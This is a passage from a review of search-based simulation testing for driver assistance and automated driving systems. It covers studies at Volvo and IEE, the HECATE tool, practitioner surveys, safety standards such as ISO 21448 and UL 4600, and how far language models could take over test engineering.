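In the parking experiment, the search varied the length of the slot and the angle of the vehicle in front. The car had to stop at least 0.3 metres from its neighbours and within 3 degrees of the slot's centre line, limits that Song and colleagues took from an ISO standard for parking systems. Six searches, each of 80 runs, found 215 critical scenarios in total. In all of them the car kept its distance but parked too crookedly, in one case by 13 degrees. The car's final angle generally grew as the slot became shorter,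 so all 215 may come from one weakness.

Song and colleagues made many decisions before their search began, although they present their method as less dependent on experts than selecting scenarios by hand. They left out pedestrians and animals because these are rare on motorways, started the vehicles at least two seconds apart, and limited all acceleration and braking to 3 metres per second squared. These choices are reasonable for ordinary traffic, and the last one was based on traffic data. But the braking limit meant that the search could never produce an emergency stop by the vehicle ahead, which may brake at 8 metres per second squared.

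Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on which parameters are chosen, and they suggest that experts help choose them. They passed the critical scenarios to Volvo's engineering teams to investigate, but report no repairs. They did not compare the scenarios with the teams' own tests, so it is unclear how many were new to the company.

### Decision trees that summarise failures

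A tool can take over some of the sorting by describing what failures have in common. In *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem (2019) combined a genetic algorithm with decision trees to test a camera-based emergency braking system at IEE, a car parts supplier in Luxembourg.

A decision tree sorts scenarios through a series of questions, such as whether the road curves and whether the car is going faster than 36 km/h. Each path through the tree ends in a group of scenarios. If most scenarios in a group are critical, the answers along its path describe a critical region. The genetic algorithm then searches within these regions, the tool builds a new tree from all the results, and the cycle repeats.

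In 15 runs of 24 hours each, this method found 731 distinct critical scenarios, compared with 411 for the same genetic algorithm without the trees. The regions also became more precise, shrinking from an average of 17 percent of the search space in the first trees to 3.5 percent in the last. The share of critical scenarios that the trees classified correctly rose from 50 to 89 percent.

In one region, the car drives faster than 36 km/h around a curve with a radius of 15 to 40 metres, and a pedestrian walking slower than 6.1 km/h crosses from a certain part of the pavement. Another region has the same type of curve but faster pedestrians, who are at risk only within a narrow range of directions. An engineer can check two such descriptions much faster than dozens of separate simulations.

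Ben Abdessalem discussed the regions in two two-hour meetings with three senior engineers at IEE, one of whom had worked on the research with her. The engineers found the descriptions understandable and consistent with their experience, because pedestrians enter the camera's view late on a curve. This suggests that the regions are realistic, but also that the engineers already suspected the weakness.

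They saw uses for the regions beyond debugging. A camera with a wider field of view, or a second camera, might detect pedestrians on curves earlier. If the extra hardware was too expensive, the car could warn drivers to slow down on such roads. An algorithm that only varies scenarios cannot compare the price of a camera with the risk that drivers may ignore a warning.

Early results did not show curves as critical, although the engineers knew they were. The researchers investigated and found that an error in the simulated sensor's output had caused some collisions to be counted as harmless. Without the engineers' knowledge, the team might have taken the results as evidence that the system was safe on curves.

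Ben Abdessalem also developed a search algorithm that repairs software. When a car has several assistance functions, a set of rules determines which command the car follows if they conflict, for example when cruise control signals it to maintain speed and emergency braking signals it to stop. The algorithm finds faulty rules, changes them and runs a test suite on each new version. It can only repair faults that the suite detects, so a rule that passes every test could still be wrong in a situation the suite doesn't include.

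### Searches built from engineers' own tests

HECATE, the tool from the e-bike project, reduces the work of writing objective functions by using checks that engineers have already written. *Simulation-based Testing of Simulink Models with Test Sequence and Test Assessment Blocks* (2022) explains how it works. In Simulink, a program for modelling control systems, engineers can describe a test with two blocks. The Test Sequence block generates the inputs over time, and the Test Assessment block checks the outputs. HECATE automatically turns the Test Assessment block into an objective function.

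Engineers also mark which values in the first block the search may change. In the e-bike example from *Test Case Generation for Simulink Models*, this block generates the desired speed, and setting its search parameter to 20 produces one test. Suppose the other block requires the actual speed to be within 1 km/h of the desired speed after five seconds. A run that is 0.4 km/h off has a margin of 0.6 km/h, and one that is 0.9 km/h off has a margin of 0.1 km/h. The search would look for a failure near the second run because its margin is smaller.

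HECATE was more effective and efficient than the baseline its developers chose, and it found a failure-revealing test in an automotive case study. It suits companies that already write their checks in this form. Other companies would have to write them first. The search can vary only the values that someone has marked as parameters, so if the engineer's sequence always accelerates before it brakes, HECATE will not test the reverse order unless a parameter allows it.

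### What practitioners say they need

Interviews and surveys reach more companies than trials do. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) reports interviews with 13 people from seven companies in Sweden, conducted because little was known about how the industry chooses and uses methods for finding critical scenarios. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) combined interviews with ten practitioners and a survey with 100 complete responses. Its interviews identified three types of testing: unit tests of individual software components, simulation and driving on roads.

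The researchers recruited survey participants through the companies they had interviewed, social media profiles and public code repositories. Such a sample can show common problems, but not what share of companies use adversarial search. A newer survey, *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), also has 100 participants, but they include researchers as well as practitioners. It covers large language models and vision models, as testing tools and as parts of the driving system.

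In the most recent study, *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one leading car company. The practitioners named 12 challenges and gave priority to two: how to test end-to-end driving systems and how to tell when that testing is complete.

The researchers found 17 relevant studies, most of them about generating critical scenarios. These could help practitioners test such systems, but not decide when testing is complete. According to the review, practitioners need methods better suited to their own circumstances. Two of the researchers work at Volvo Cars, and a company with different products might set other priorities.

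Companies explain their choices more clearly in their own accounts. Waymo leaves adversarial search out of its collision avoidance tests to keep them repeatable. ANYbotics used search and still had repeatable tests, because it reused the search-generated tests as a fixed set.

### What the standards require

Safety standards generally let manufacturers choose their test methods if they can justify the choice. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that do not come from a malfunction. It classifies scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Engineers have to deal with the known hazardous scenarios and reduce the unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

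Each newly confirmed failure from a search moves a scenario from the unknown hazardous group to the known hazardous group. The engineers can then change the software, restrict where the car drives, or show that the risk is tolerable. But the number of failures found does not show how many remain, so the manufacturer needs other evidence, such as road trials or randomly sampled tests, to argue that few are left. It also has to set and justify its own criterion for acceptable risk.

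ISO 34502, published in 2022, provides a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation of automated driving on motorways. It groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty comes from perception, other traffic or control of the vehicle. It distinguishes reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions from the rest, using a competent and careful human driver as the reference. A team using a search tool could apply this by limiting parameters to foreseeable values and replaying each collision with a model of such a driver to check whether it was preventable.

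UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard doesn't prescribe particular test methods, so a manufacturer could include search results, but it would have to explain why the simulator, parameter ranges and objective function were suitable. Independent assessors can then challenge that explanation, for example by asking why no simulated vehicle brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared.

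United Nations rules apply in the countries that adopt them. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires them to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. The UN forum for vehicle regulations planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would require a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. New UN regulations usually take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one would not have come into force before the end of 2026 even if adopted in June.

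### Whether generated tests count as evidence

A generated test that exposes a failure is good evidence of a defect once engineers have reproduced the failure and confirmed that the system should have performed better. If the system passes the same test after a repair, that shows the repair works for the values used in the test. A search that finds no failures does not yield a failure rate. Search results can still support a safety case alongside other evidence, as they did for ACAS X.

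ISO 26262 and EN 50128 call for links between requirements and tests, so engineers have to connect a generated test to a requirement and state the expected result before it can join the formal record. The tool in the train control comparison derived its tests from the code, so the tests would not have provided these links by themselves. Engineers also have to save each test's exact values, software version and simulator settings so that an assessor can repeat it.

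The manufacturer is responsible for the remaining risk, whichever tool produced the tests. Under the UN system, the manufacturer applies to an authority for approval and must supply the evidence. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. A supplier may share legal liability for a faulty search tool, but the manufacturer must still decide whether the vehicle is safe enough to release.

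### How much language models could take over

Supporters of language models think they could automate the tasks that earlier search tools left to people. A model can read a crash report, suggest hazards, translate a requirement into a formula and summarise the failures. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues showed that it can also choose the tests. If models could also write reliable objective functions, they would remove the obstacle that Vos and colleagues identified in 2013.

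Sceptics point to errors that are easy to miss, such as the mismatched movements that Gao and colleagues found in generated scenarios. Newer models will probably make fewer such errors, but reviewers can become less attentive when errors are rare, and may be more likely to miss the ones that remain.

An error in a requirement does more damage than one in a single scenario. For example, the earlier requirement was that the software command full braking no later than 1.4 seconds before a predicted collision. A model might mistranslate this as "full braking occurs at some point in the last 1.4 seconds". A car that brakes only 0.5 seconds before impact would satisfy this version. If the team had no other check, a search could run for weeks without reporting the late braking.

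Engineers make this kind of mistake too, and a simple check can catch it whoever wrote the formula. An engineer prepares one run in which the car brakes two seconds before the predicted collision and another in which it brakes only half a second before. The first should pass and the second should fail, but the wrong formula passes both, which exposes the error before the search begins. A language model could suggest such runs, but an engineer should confirm the expected results, because a model that got the requirement wrong may get these results wrong in the same way.

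Automation is therefore easiest to justify where people or programs can easily check the output, such as a draft formula or a summary of failures. It is harder to justify for deciding which hazards matter and how much risk to accept, because no simulation can confirm that those decisions are right. No trial described here gave a language model responsibility for the whole process on a commercial safety-critical system, so claims about how much engineering time this would save remain untested.

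### Who does each task

The table shows the division of work that these trials and the earlier evidence support.

| Task | Who does it | Supporting finding |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Engineers, possibly with suggestions from a language model | Uber's operators often met pedestrians outside crosswalks, but its software requirements did not reflect this |
| Write requirements | Engineers | HECATE can search only against checks that engineers have written |
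| Set parameter ranges | Engineers | At Volvo Cars, Song and colleagues excluded hard braking before the search began |
| Define the objective | Engineers, with some automatic translation | Vos and colleagues found this time-consuming, and HECATE derives it from existing checks |
| Search for failures | Tool, sometimes steered by engineers | Ben Abdessalem's tool found 731 critical scenarios, and Marculescu and colleagues let engineers change the weights |
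| Sort the results | Engineers, helped by tools that group failures | Delphi's engineers dismissed six of 15 worst cases as small deviations |
| Diagnose the cause | Engineers, helped by decision trees | At IEE, knowledge of curved roads led to the discovery of a sensor error in the simulation |
| Fix the software | Engineers, with experimental automatic repair | Kim and colleagues patched four faults in Apollo by hand, and Ben Abdessalem's algorithm repairs decision rules |
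| Maintain the regression suite | Engineers choose the tests and a tool reruns them | Three of four engineers would add some generated tests to their regular suite |
| Approve the release | The manufacturer, subject to any required approval | ISO 21448 leaves it to the manufacturer to justify what risk is acceptable |
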